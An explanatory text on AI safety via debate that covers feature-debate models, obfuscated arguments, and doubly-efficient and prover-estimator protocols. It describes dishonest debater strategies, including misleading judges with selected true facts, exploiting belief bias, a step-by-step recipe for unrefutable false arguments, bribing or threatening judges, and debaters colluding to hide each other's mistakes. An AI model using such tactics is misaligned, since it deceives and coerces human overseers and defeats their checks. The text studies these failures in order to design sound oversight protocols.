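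Even with commitment, the liar won on 11.1% of images with six pixels, so for those images lying was the better strategy. When the liar won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because of the rules. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the game allowed debaters to show only pixels that were not black.

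## The view that the best strategy is to exploit the judge's beliefs

In the digit experiment, the liar won on about one image in nine by choosing true pixels that misled the judge. Kovařík and Carey built a general model of debate to find out when this can happen. In their model, debaters do best by giving an answer that the judge will believe after the arguments. Debate works if that answer is true, but if it is false, two perfect debaters will both give it anyway, and an honest debater will lose.

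### Worlds, answers and errors

The model starts with four things that the designer of a debate usually can't change:

- a set of possible worlds, with a prior distribution that gives their probabilities
- a set of questions and a set of answers
- a deviation τ(q, a, w), which measures how far answer a to question q is from the truth in world w
- a set of experiments, each of which tells the judge something about the actual world

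If the question is which restaurant to visit, τ could measure how disappointed the user would be at each one, and an experiment could be looking at two menus. If a question has one right answer, τ can be 0 for that answer and 1 for all others.

The designer chooses everything else, including which arguments the debaters may make, when they must stop, which experiment the judge runs and how the payoffs depend on the result. The game mostly follows the rules of the 2018 proposal. Both debaters see a world drawn at random from the prior, then choose their answers at the same time. After the arguments, the judge runs one experiment, and each debater gets a payoff between −1 and 1. The user adopts the answer of the debater with the higher payoff, or picks one of the two answers at random if they tie.

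The deviation of the adopted answer is the debate error.

This game is easier to solve because it splits into two phases. Once the debaters have chosen their answers, only their arguments can affect the payoffs. This argument phase has perfect information, and it has a value for each pair of answers. In the answering phase, the debaters in effect choose a row and a column of a table of these values. If a coin toss decides who argues first and the rules treat both debaters alike, the table describes a symmetric game, so each debater's expected payoff under best play is 0.

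Kovařík and Carey call a debate ε-truth-promoting in a given world if the error is at most ε in every transcript that can occur in any Nash equilibrium. The debate is ε-truth-promoting if this holds in every world that the prior allows, and simply truth-promoting if ε can be 0. They also define a weaker version that limits only the average error. One very unlikely world is enough to violate the worst-case definition, which also ignores what the judge believed beforehand. A debate that leaves an ignorant judge ignorant can therefore count as just as bad as one that misleads a well-informed judge.

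### Debates in which every argument is a true fact

To get definite results, Kovařík and Carey studied a simple version of the game called feature debate, which they based on the pixel game. In feature debate, a world is an infinite list of features, each a number from 0 to 1. The question asks for the value of some function f of these features, and this value is also from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

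Each argument reveals the true value of one feature that nobody has revealed yet, and each debater makes N arguments. The model leaves out lies about features, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. After all 2N arguments, the judge works out the average value of f over the worlds that fit the revealed facts, weighted by the prior. This average, f̂, is the judge's final belief. If the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, debater 1 gets

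|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and debater 2 gets the negative of this. Each debater therefore wants to be close to the judge's final belief and wants its opponent to be far from it.

The judge knows the prior and calculates perfectly, but treats the facts as if nobody had selected them. If a debater showed only the sunny days in a weather record, this judge would expect sunshine. A shrewder judge would wonder about the missing days. Heckett and Conitzer instead base the rule for choosing a winner on the idea that the right side usually has better arguments available.

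### The interval of best answers

Suppose debater 1 has given the higher answer. Its payoff never falls when the judge's belief rises, so it argues for the highest belief it can get, while debater 2 argues for the lowest. If the debater who wants a high belief speaks first, the judge's belief ends at

ℓ = max over i₁ of [ min over i₂ of [ max over i₃ of [ … f̂ ] ] ]

where i₁, i₂ and so on are the features they reveal. If that debater speaks second, the belief ends at

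h = min over i₁ of [ max over i₂ of [ min over i₃ of [ … f̂ ] ] ]

Because the last speaker has the advantage, ℓ is never greater than h. A coin toss decides the order, so the belief ends at ℓ or h with equal probability, and debater 1's expected payoff is

½(|ℓ − a₂| + |h − a₂|) − ½(|ℓ − a₁| + |h − a₁|)

If an answer lies between ℓ and h, its distances from the two ends add up to h − ℓ. If it lies outside the interval by a distance d, they add up to h − ℓ + 2d. The expected payoff therefore simplifies to d₂ − d₁, where d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the two answers from the interval. (The published proof arrives at half this amount, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

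So every answer from ℓ to h is a dominant strategy, and any answer outside the interval does worse. The formula does not include the true answer, so if the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and the true answer is 0.9, an honest debater loses 0.3 on average to an opponent who answers 0.5. Under best play, the largest possible error is the distance from the truth to the farther end of the interval.

### One fact too many

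Feature debate is truth-promoting whenever the question depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone and the judge will know the answer. The debater who wants the judge's belief to be high can therefore guarantee at least the true value, and the debater who wants it to be low can keep it from exceeding that value, so both ℓ and h must equal the truth.

If the question depends on N + 1 features, this guarantee no longer holds. Kovařík and Carey proved that the error can then be 1, the largest possible error, in the worst world, and that for some questions it averages ½ over all worlds. They used a different kind of question for each result.

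Suppose someone asks whether all ten bolts on a machine are tight. The judge initially gives each bolt an even chance of being tight, independently of the others, and in fact they all are. Alice, who argues for yes, has to show the judge all ten bolts, one per argument. Bob only has to avoid showing them, so he talks about the colour of the machine. After five arguments each, the judge thinks the probability that all the bolts are tight is 1/32, or about 3%. After nine it is 1/2, and it reaches 1 with the tenth. Kovařík and Carey call a debate about such an AND question unfair because one side has to prove much more than the other.

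The error after nine arguments is ½ here because the judge gives each bolt a ½ chance of being tight. If that chance were only 1%, the judge would see nine tight bolts and still give only a 1% probability that all the bolts are tight, for an error of 0.99. To get an error of exactly 1, Kovařík and Carey let each feature take any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and asked whether N + 1 of them all equal 1. The judge gives this probability zero until the last of those features is revealed.

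However, an AND question seldom causes trouble. If any bolt is loose, Bob can settle the question with one argument by showing it. If each bolt is equally likely to be tight or loose, all ten are tight in only one world in 1,024, so the average error is about 0.0005 when each debater has nine arguments.

XOR questions are worse because debates about them fail in every world. Suppose a staircase light has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Whether the light is on depends on two features, and each debater can reveal one fact, so N is 1. A judge who sees only one switch learns nothing about the light, because the other is still equally likely to be up or down.

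Say both switches are up, so the light is off. Bob wants the judge to believe that it is off, and Alice that it is on. The table shows how strongly the judge believes, at the end, that the light is on.

| | Alice reveals a switch | Alice reveals something irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob reveals the other switch** | 0 | ½ |
| **Bob reveals something irrelevant** | ½ | ½ |

Alice avoids the switches, and Bob can't show both with one argument, so the belief is ½ whoever speaks first. If the light were on, Alice would need both switches and Bob would refuse to help. So ℓ and h are both ½ in every world, and debater 1's expected payoffs in the answering phase are as follows:

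| | Debater 2 answers 0 | Debater 2 answers ½ | Debater 2 answers 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1 answers 0** | 0 | −½ | 0 |
| **Debater 1 answers ½** | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| **Debater 1 answers 1** | 0 | −½ | 0 |

Both debaters answer ½, although the light is never half on. A debater that told the truth would lose ½ every time. If each debater had two arguments, either could show both switches, so both debaters would have to tell the truth.

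This failure is less harmful than it sounds. The debate leaves the judge's probability that the light is on at ½, where it started. Since the light is either on or off, an answer of ½ is a fairly clear sign that the debate was too short to settle the question.

### Distractions and reversals

Other debates can leave the judge further from the truth than before. Kovařík and Carey add an unlikely problem to a question, along with an equally unlikely fix. For example, suppose a restaurant is worth visiting if its chef is in, which has a probability of 50%. But if there has recently been a fire in the kitchen, the restaurant is worth visiting only if the owner has repaired the damage and passed an inspection. The fire, the repair and the inspection each have a probability of 1%. In fact the chef is in and all three have happened, so the restaurant is worth visiting.

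Each debater can make one argument. Bob mentions the fire. Alice can mention the repair or the inspection but not both, and the judge's estimate of the chance that the restaurant is worth visiting falls from about 50% to 0.5%. Alice does no better by speaking first. Without the fire, she would have needed only one argument, that the chef is in.

A dishonest debater can use several distractions to exhaust the judge's patience. If it takes three arguments to prove the answer to the original question and four to explain away each of five distractions, the honest debater needs 23 arguments, while the dishonest debater needs five.

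The judge's belief can also swing back and forth, with the judge confident each time. Suppose the light has ten switches and is on when an odd number of them are up. The judge thinks each switch has only a 1% chance of being up, but all ten are. At first the judge thinks there is a 9% chance that the light is on. After seeing one switch that is up, the judge expects the others to be down and raises this to 92%. A second one lowers it to 7%, and a third raises it to 93%. With one argument each, the interval of best answers runs from 0.09 to 0.92, although the light is off.

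In this example, a judge with an accurate prior would almost never see ten switches up, which has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. But Kovařík and Carey warned that such failures could become normal if the judge's prior is wrong. If the switches are really up half the time, at least two of the ten are up in 99% of worlds. In those worlds, the last speaker can push the judge's belief below 10% or above 90%, whichever it prefers.

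### Checking the speaking order

If both debaters choose answers from the interval, the second to argue gains exactly the distance between the two answers, so up to h − ℓ of the payoff can depend on the coin toss. The truth can't be close to both ends of a wide interval, so the largest error under best play is at least half of h − ℓ. Kovařík and Carey derived a simple test from this: if reversing the order of the arguments changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

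The results that Irving and colleagues reported for handwritten digits fit this rule, though four settings are not many.

| Setting | Honest debater's gain from moving second | Share of images where the liar won |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, liar does not commit | 17.4 points | 40.3% |
| 6 pixels, liar does not commit | 14.1 points | 25.6% |
| 4 pixels, liar commits | 2.9 points | 14.8% |
| 6 pixels, liar commits | 3.0 points | 11.1% |

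Passing the test is much weaker evidence. In the debates about the bolts and the two switches, ℓ equals h, so the order makes no difference, but the answer is still wrong. The test also works only if the debaters disagree, because two debaters with the same answer always get 0.

If the order is fixed in advance, the second speaker's best strategy is to choose ℓ or h with equal probability. The first speaker then chooses answers between ℓ and h that average to the midpoint. In the debate about ten switches, the second speaker would answer 9% half the time and 92% the other half, even though the facts are the same.

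### Evidence that adds up

Debates go better when each fact bears on the question separately. The pros and cons of a car roughly do this, as do different people's replies to a survey. Kovařík and Carey modelled this with a hidden fact X, which is either true or false, and features that are independent of each other once X is known. The debate question is how likely X is, given all the features.

The judge's belief is easiest to follow in log-odds. A probability p has log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0 and higher probabilities become positive. When the judge learns a new fact, the log-odds change by the logarithm of how many times more likely that fact is if X is true than if X is false. This change is the strength of the evidence, so evidence of strength 2 is about 7.4 times more likely if X is true than if X is false. The strengths of separate pieces of evidence add up.

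Suppose the judge starts at 0. The evidence for X has strengths 2, 1 and 1, and the evidence against it has strengths 1.5 and 0.2. Each debater reveals its strongest evidence.

| Arguments per side | Evidence for | Evidence against | Final log-odds | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 91% |

By the third turn, the debater arguing against X has run out of evidence and says something irrelevant. The judge has then heard all the evidence, so 91% is the true answer. The order of speaking does not matter because it does not affect the sum. The interval shrinks to a point, and both debaters have to give the same answer.

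The remaining error in log-odds is the difference between the total strengths of the evidence each side has not yet presented. After one argument each, the side for X has 2 left and the side against has 0.2, so the judge's log-odds are 0.5 instead of 2.3, an error of 1.8. The error can be large if one side has a few strong points and the other has many weak ones. Suppose there is one piece of evidence for X with strength 2 and a hundred pieces against it with strength 0.1 each. After five arguments per side, the judge believes X with 82% confidence, though all the evidence together would give 0.03%. The judge would need to hear more than 20 arguments from each side before considering X unlikely.

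If the debaters reveal their strongest evidence first, the judge can sometimes stop early. In the first example, after two arguments each, the side against X has just used evidence of strength 0.2. Its third argument can't be stronger than that, so the log-odds will end at 1.1 or more. If the debaters answered 90% and 10%, the first answer is already certain to win. A judge who knows that at most five features matter can also tell that only one remains, with a strength of at most 1, so the true log-odds lie between 0.3 and 2.3. But the payoffs give debaters no reason to start with their best evidence, since the order doesn't affect the total.

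Real arguments are often less independent than they look. Two newspaper articles based on the same interview should not count as two independent pieces of evidence, and debaters can exploit a judge who counts them that way.

### Facts that matter less and less

Debate can also do well if the judge knows beforehand that some features matter more than others. In another version of the model, each argument reveals only one more binary digit of a feature. The judge first learns which half of its range the feature is in, then which quarter, and so on, much as one might learn somebody's city before their address. Kovařík and Carey assumed that the first feature can change the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, the third by at most L/8, and so on. In symbols, for any two worlds w and w′,

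|f(w) − f(w′)| ≤ L × (|w₁ − w′₁|/2 + |w₂ − w′₂|/4 + |w₃ − w′₃|/8 + …)

This is an example of a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function can change.

Either debater can now reveal digits in batches: one digit of feature 1, then one each of features 1 and 2, then one each of features 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After n batches, or n(n + 1)/2 arguments, every world still possible has an answer within L(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹ of the truth. The opponent can't undo this, because its arguments are also true and can only rule out more worlds. Since both debaters have this option, ℓ and h are both within this distance of the truth.

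If L is 1, ten arguments from each debater limit the error to 0.19, and 55 from each limit it to 0.006, even if the answer depends on infinitely many features. The paper also states a simpler bound, L/2^⌊√N⌋, which is a little too strong for some short debates. XOR questions do not satisfy a useful condition of this kind, since the last switch matters as much as the first. Users would also need to know that the importance of the facts shrinks fast enough, which may be hard to tell for a question they can't answer themselves.

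### Playing to a human judge

In the model, the debaters know exactly what the judge believes and how each fact will change those beliefs. AI debaters with a human judge would have to guess. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, when the judge had no assigned persona, debaters very rarely defended a position they did not hold. This is at most a hint that debaters who know little about the judge will stick to what they believe, because the paper describes its measure of the models' beliefs as relatively weak.

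Capable debaters would probably learn more about their judges. Irving and colleagues expected the best strategies to include influencing belief bias, the human tendency to assess an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. They thought this would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and would do harm otherwise.

Debaters might also do things that feature debate leaves out, such as bribing or threatening the judge. Kovařík and Carey pointed out that a threat could work even if the debater couldn't carry it out, as long as the judge believed it could. And if the payoffs were not strictly opposed, both debaters might gain by keeping quiet about each other's mistakes. Kovařík and Carey suggested holding a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but admitted that this question could be harder to judge than the original one.

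### The case for bigger claims

The main objection to feature debate is that it leaves out what makes debate powerful. Its debaters can reveal facts one at a time, but they can't make claims that summarise many facts. By contrast, Irving and colleagues did not consider the limit of one pixel each a serious constraint in the game about the photograph of a cat or a dog. In that game, Alice can say what colour a pixel is without revealing it. If she lies, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is right. The judge can therefore accept many facts without checking any of them.

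High-level claims would fix all the examples of failure above:

- Alice says that all ten bolts are tight. Bob has to name a loose one, and the judge checks it.
- Alice says whether an odd or even number of switches are up in each half of the row, and they narrow the dispute by halving, as in the debate about prime numbers. With 1,024 switches, this takes ten rounds.
- Bob brings up five distractions. Alice says that all the fixes are in place, and Bob has to name one that is missing.

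The PSPACE theorem relies on such claims too. The failures therefore say little about debates in which the debaters can make and challenge them.

Kovařík and Carey largely accepted this. They wrote that high-level claims and the commitments they create "seem critical for the success of debate", because it should be easier to stay consistent when describing the real world. A debater could then lose by contradicting its answer or an earlier statement, or by making a false claim specific enough for the judge to check. They suggested modelling this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of many facts depend on each other, with each claim concerning one point in the network. They liked the idea as theory but doubted it would be practical, since such networks are hard to obtain and require a lot of computation.

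They offered the three kinds of difficult question as analogies to failures in realistic debates, and some of the analogies hold despite the objection. A high-level claim saves time only if the judge understands it. If the truth takes more explanation than the judge can follow, while the falsehood fits what the judge already thinks, the debaters still do best by answering with the falsehood. High-level claims also make lying possible again, and a debater can expose a false claim only if it can find the mistake, as with the prime numbers.

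## Lies that are too hard to refute

In the debate about counting primes, Bob could expose Alice's false total only because he could count the primes himself. Real debaters have limited computing power, and some lies take far more of it to refute than to tell. Some researchers therefore hold a third view of the debate game, that honesty is the best strategy only under rules that let an honest debater win with the computing power it has.

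### Physics debates between people

The view grew out of experiments with human debaters, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 and described in *Writeup*. Experts stood in for very capable AI systems. One defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other defended a wrong one. A judge who knew less physics had up to ten minutes to read the debate and choose between the two answers. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. When it melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

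The early debates let people write whatever they liked, and did not work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case. Barnes and colleagues therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters make a few short claims and object to each other's. The next round covers only one of the disputed claims, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

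Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. An increase for the ice and air together would make it spill, but there is no such increase. The debater could switch between the two meanings, depending on which step the opponent attacked.

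To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. Suppose Alice made the argument about the iceberg. Bob asks a copy of her from that moment what she means by "the iceberg". The copy doesn't know which step he plans to attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it says the ice alone, Bob attacks the second step, and if it says the ice and air together, he attacks the first. If he asks several times and gets different answers, he can show the judge the contradiction.

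Cross-examining a language model is easy, because one can rerun it with the later messages removed. People can't be copied, so for human debaters Barnes and colleagues proposed relying on good faith. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters would go back to the original claim, settle what it meant and replay the debate from there. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate to problems in NEXP, because a debater can question its opponent about any part of an argument far too long to write down and catch inconsistent answers.

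Barnes and colleagues suspected that a game with copies has no equilibrium. They compared it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other and a team loses if its members choose different moves. Each player wants to be predictable to its teammate but not to its opponents, who think exactly as its teammate does. The minimax theorem doesn't guarantee an equilibrium here, because it assumes that a player can pick a whole strategy at random, and copies that can't communicate have no way to make the same random choice.

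Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a follow-up from December 2020, listed several more changes to the rules:

- If a debater's claims are all true but misleading together, the opponent can dispute whether they support the answer.
- Debaters pay a small part of their score to choose the next topic, so that they can't keep returning to the same question forever.
- Debaters who state probabilities get a score for accuracy. If judges simply picked a winner, a debater who claimed 99.99% certainty would beat an honest one who said 98% in 98 cases out of 100.

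### Flaws that neither debater can find

None of these rules solved the main problem, which was that a dishonest debater could make a wrong argument that the honest debater couldn't refute. Barnes had run into this while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts out of two pipes. She believed that without friction both jets had to go equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument contained a mistake, but she couldn't find it, and under the rules an argument stood unless the opponent could point to a flaw.

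Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem. An obfuscated argument has a few flawed steps among many sound ones. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

They also gave a recipe for such arguments. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that has about a 50% chance of being true. Then she makes two claims:

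1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Bob doesn't know which claim is false, so he has to guess. Alice can defend either claim by splitting it in two in the same way, using a new statement that neither she nor Bob can settle. After ten rounds, Bob could have reached any of 1,024 claims. Only one of them is false, so his chance of reaching it is 1 in 1,024.

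Judges can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest arguments are often long, and a liar can object to them in the same words an honest debater would use against a flawed one. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says there is a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks a few steps, those steps will probably all be correct. Cross-examining Alice doesn't help either, because she doesn't know where the flaw is.

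As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, people could construct arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying. They concluded that judges can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would reveal its flaws. The argument must therefore be fairly short, or so robust that it would take many flaws to overturn it.

This evidence is suggestive but informal. Barnes and Christiano reported no win rates, and Barnes told a reader that they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Irving and others had already pointed out that best play might take too much computing power. The experiments then showed that a dishonest person can create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues took this as a sign that AI debaters would probably drift towards obfuscation in some settings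 too.

### Is this number prime?

An example from mathematics shows the flaw. Someone multiplies two secret primes, each with hundreds of digits, and asks whether the product N is prime. The example assumes that the debaters can't factor N in any practical amount of time, though nobody has proved that factoring is this hard.

Bob, who is honest, can still tell that N is not prime. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, which shows that 91 is not prime without revealing its factors, 7 and 13. Similar tests work quickly on huge numbers.

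*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a strategy in which Alice says that N is prime, splits the possible factors into intervals, and claims for each interval that it contains no factor. She only has to go up to the square root of N, because a number that isn't prime always has a factor at or below its square root. For 91, the intervals could be 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9. The third claim is false because 7 divides 91. If Bob couldn't factor 91, he would have a one in four chance of picking the false claim.

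Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, whose square root is about 10³⁰⁸. Alice could split the range below that square root into a thousand intervals that seem equally likely to contain the factor, then split the one Bob picks into a thousand more, and so on. After three rounds, Bob would have a one-in-a-billion chance of having picked an interval that contains the factor. Alice would have used almost no computing power, and she wouldn't know where the factor is either.

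The 2018 theorem about PSPACE gives an honest opponent unlimited computing power, so it can always pick a false part of a false claim. Here one of the intervals does contain a factor, but Bob can't tell which. The judge can easily check whether a single number divides N, so the judge is not at fault.

Barnes and Christiano argued that when debaters run in polynomial time, judges can essentially trust only answers in the class MA. These answers have proofs short enough to write out in full, and a polynomial-time checker can verify them using coin tosses. This is far less than the original hope of PSPACE.

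Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could explain to the judge that mistakes in the proof of a primality test are much easier to find than factors. If nobody can find a mistake in his proof, it is probably correct, whereas failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. They saw no such obvious difference between the honest and dishonest arguments about physics.

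### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed rules under which Bob never has to guess. The debaters and the judge first agree on a program, which can be a list of instructions in ordinary language. Some of its steps may be questions for a person. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn might give these instructions:

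1. Search for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws.
3. Keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks.
4. Combine the results with a given statistical method.

Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement. The model represents the person who decides this as a human-judgement oracle, a black box that answers one small question at a time. The debaters may consult the oracle too, but in practice they do this by predicting what a person would say, so only the judge's questions take up a person's time.

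If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the debate is very simple:

1. Alice writes out the whole computation, including her predictions of the human answers.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

If there are 400 studies to assess, carrying out the plan without AI takes 400 human judgements, but the debate takes only one. The protocol described earlier for circuits with a million gates uses the same method.

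Bob can find the error because he can run the program himself and compare the results. Alice can't lead him into a search that neither can complete, since the program fixes the steps in advance. If she has to follow a primality test, for example, she can't make arguments about intervals instead.

Debaters can also come up with their own arguments. In this version, Alice first writes a solution and a justification for it, and the agreed program checks them. An obfuscated argument fails here. A person can't directly confirm that a huge interval contains no factor, so a careful checking program would reject that claim unless Alice proved it. Proving it by trying every number in the interval would make the argument far too long to write. The theorem for this version doesn't count the work of finding the solution.

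The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater does little more work than running the program would take. It wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so in the version without noise its maximin value is 1.

Human judgement also gives debate an advantage over methods with a single AI system. The proof that one prover is enough for PSPACE needs a mathematical description of every step, and nobody has one for a person's judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a result that no single-prover method can work for every program that queries a black box. If one wrong answer from the black box can change the outcome, the judge has to check them all, unless a second debater points to the wrong one. The paper shows that a single prover is enough if a small fraction of wrong answers can't change the outcome,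 because the judge can then check a random sample.

### When people disagree

Different people may give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed a second protocol, in which the oracle answers yes with some probability. It works through the program one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is a yes. For instance, she might predict that 75% of people would say that a certain study is flawed.
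2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
3. If the result is at most Alice's probability, the entry is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. Bob can stop the debate and challenge the probability Alice gave. The judge then puts the question to many people. If their answers are close enough to her prediction, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

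If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides who wins.

Suppose the random numbers are 0.62 and 0.85. They add up to 1.47, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.47. This is less than 0.75, so the entry is yes and the study counts as flawed. The debaters get the numbers by cross-examining copies that haven't seen the other number. As long as one number is truly random, the result is too, so a dishonest debater can't influence it.

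Alice could still cheat by misstating every probability slightly. Say a contract has 100 sections and is acceptable only if a reader approves every one. If each section has a 98% chance of approval, the whole contract has a chance of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If Alice says 100% each time, the contract always passes, although each of her claims is off by only two percentage points.

To limit this kind of cheating, the theorem requires a Lipschitz condition. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability that the program says yes must change by less than K × δ. For the contract, K has to be at least 43, since a change of 0.02 can raise the final probability by 0.87. If approval of more than half the sections were enough, K could be less than 2.

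The table shows the resources each protocol needs for a program that takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, where each question to a person is l bits long. It includes a version of the halving protocol for debates without cross-examination. In this version, Bob finds the false half by rerunning the program.

| Protocol | Work for each honest debater | Work for the judge | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
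| Halving | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Full computation | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Noisy answers | O(K² T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

O(1) means that the number of questions doesn't grow with the length of the program. With noisy answers, the honest debater wins with a probability of at least 3/5. Taking the majority verdict of 101 separate debates raises this to about 98%.

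The noisy protocol saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. Otherwise K² is about as large as T or larger, and people could answer every question in the program with the same effort.

Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires the judge to collect about 20 million answers after a challenge, to check whether Alice's probability is right to within 1/600. The constants probably keep the proof simple, and a practical version could use far fewer answers. But estimating a probability reliably to within one percentage point still takes thousands of answers.

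The protocol also handles disagreement only when it is random. If most people are wrong about a question, Alice has to predict their mistake to win. In slides for a 2024 machine-learning conference, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed both obfuscated arguments and biases of this kind as problems for future work.

### The price of a complete argument

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by giving up much of what made debate attractive. In the 2018 proposal, debaters explored one branch of an enormous argument and never had to write down the rest. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The prover-estimator paper, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, gives the example of an AI system that writes software. The system would have to explain in advance how and why every piece of the code works, and its documentation would have to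 answer every plausible criticism.

Debaters may be unable to give short justifications that people can check for the tasks where people most need help. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may solve a problem quickly with a rule of thumb learned from its training data, but a justification that a human can check could be about as long as the training data.

Suppose an AI system's argument has 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so the full version has a million steps. If Alice could write the short version first and then expand only the step that Bob disputes, she would write 2,000 steps. But she could also fill the short version with claims that neither debater can verify, one of which is false. Bob would then have to expand them all to find the false one, and the debate would again need about a million steps.

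A reader of the 2020 post suggested much the same remedy, in which debaters first write out their arguments in full and then quote from each other's. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined running debates in practice. But it limits debate to the complexity class MA.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also considers a trick that might make it safe to expand only one step. Bob multiplies two primes himself and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain interval contains a factor of the product. If he has put a factor there and she claims to know that there isn't one, he has caught her pretending. But Bob must be able to make up questions that look just like the real ones and whose answers he knows. For some problems, such as finding an input that gives a particular kind of output from a cryptographic hash function, making up even one such question is too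 hard. More recent protocols, including prover-estimator debate and the one by Li and colleagues, return to expanding one step at a time, but penalise arguments that a few small errors could overturn.

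## Rules that penalise fragile arguments

Obfuscated arguments work because Bob has to say where the flaw is. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, so he can admit that he doesn't know. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released this protocol in June 2025 and corrected an error in it in July 2026. Like the 2018 proposal, and unlike doubly-efficient debate, it lets the debaters follow one branch of an argument without writing out the rest. The drawback is that Alice can lose with a true argument if a few small errors would overturn it.

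### One round of prover-estimator debate

Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. The first claim under debate is that the answer is yes, and each round has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims. An agreed rule, such as "all of them must be true" or "most of them must be true", determines whether the larger claim holds.
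3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. This also gives a probability for each sub-claim by itself.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities, and applies the rule to it. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

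After the last round, Alice says whether Bob's probability for the final sub-claim is too high or too low, and the judge decides whether that sub-claim is true. Earlier protocols let the opponent choose where the debate went next, but here Alice chooses because she is now the one who has to find a mistake.

For a debate with three rounds, Alice's payoff is

R = i/ρ⁴ + s₃(m₃ − p₃)/ρ³ + s₂(m₂ − p₂)/ρ² + s₁(m₁ − p₁)/ρ + s₀(v − p₀)

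and Bob's is −R. The symbols mean the following:

- i is 1 if Alice's answer matches a yes or no drawn at random using Bob's first probability, and 0 otherwise.
- p₃ is Bob's probability for the original claim, and p₂, p₁ and p₀ are his probabilities for the sub-claims Alice picks.
- s is 1 if Alice says that Bob's probability is too low, −1 if she says it is too high, and 0 if she accepts it.
- m is 1 if the combination drawn in that round makes the claim true, and 0 otherwise.
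- v is 1 if the judge says that the last sub-claim is true, and 0 otherwise.

The number ρ, which is at least 1, sets how fragile an argument the rules allow. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. With d rounds, the first term is i/ρᵈ⁺¹, and the judge's verdict still counts in full.

### A bug that neither debater can find

Suppose Alice claims that a program has no bugs. Both debaters know from a failed test that exactly one of its ten modules contains a bug, but neither knows which. The debate has one round. Alice splits her claim into ten subclaims, one for each module.

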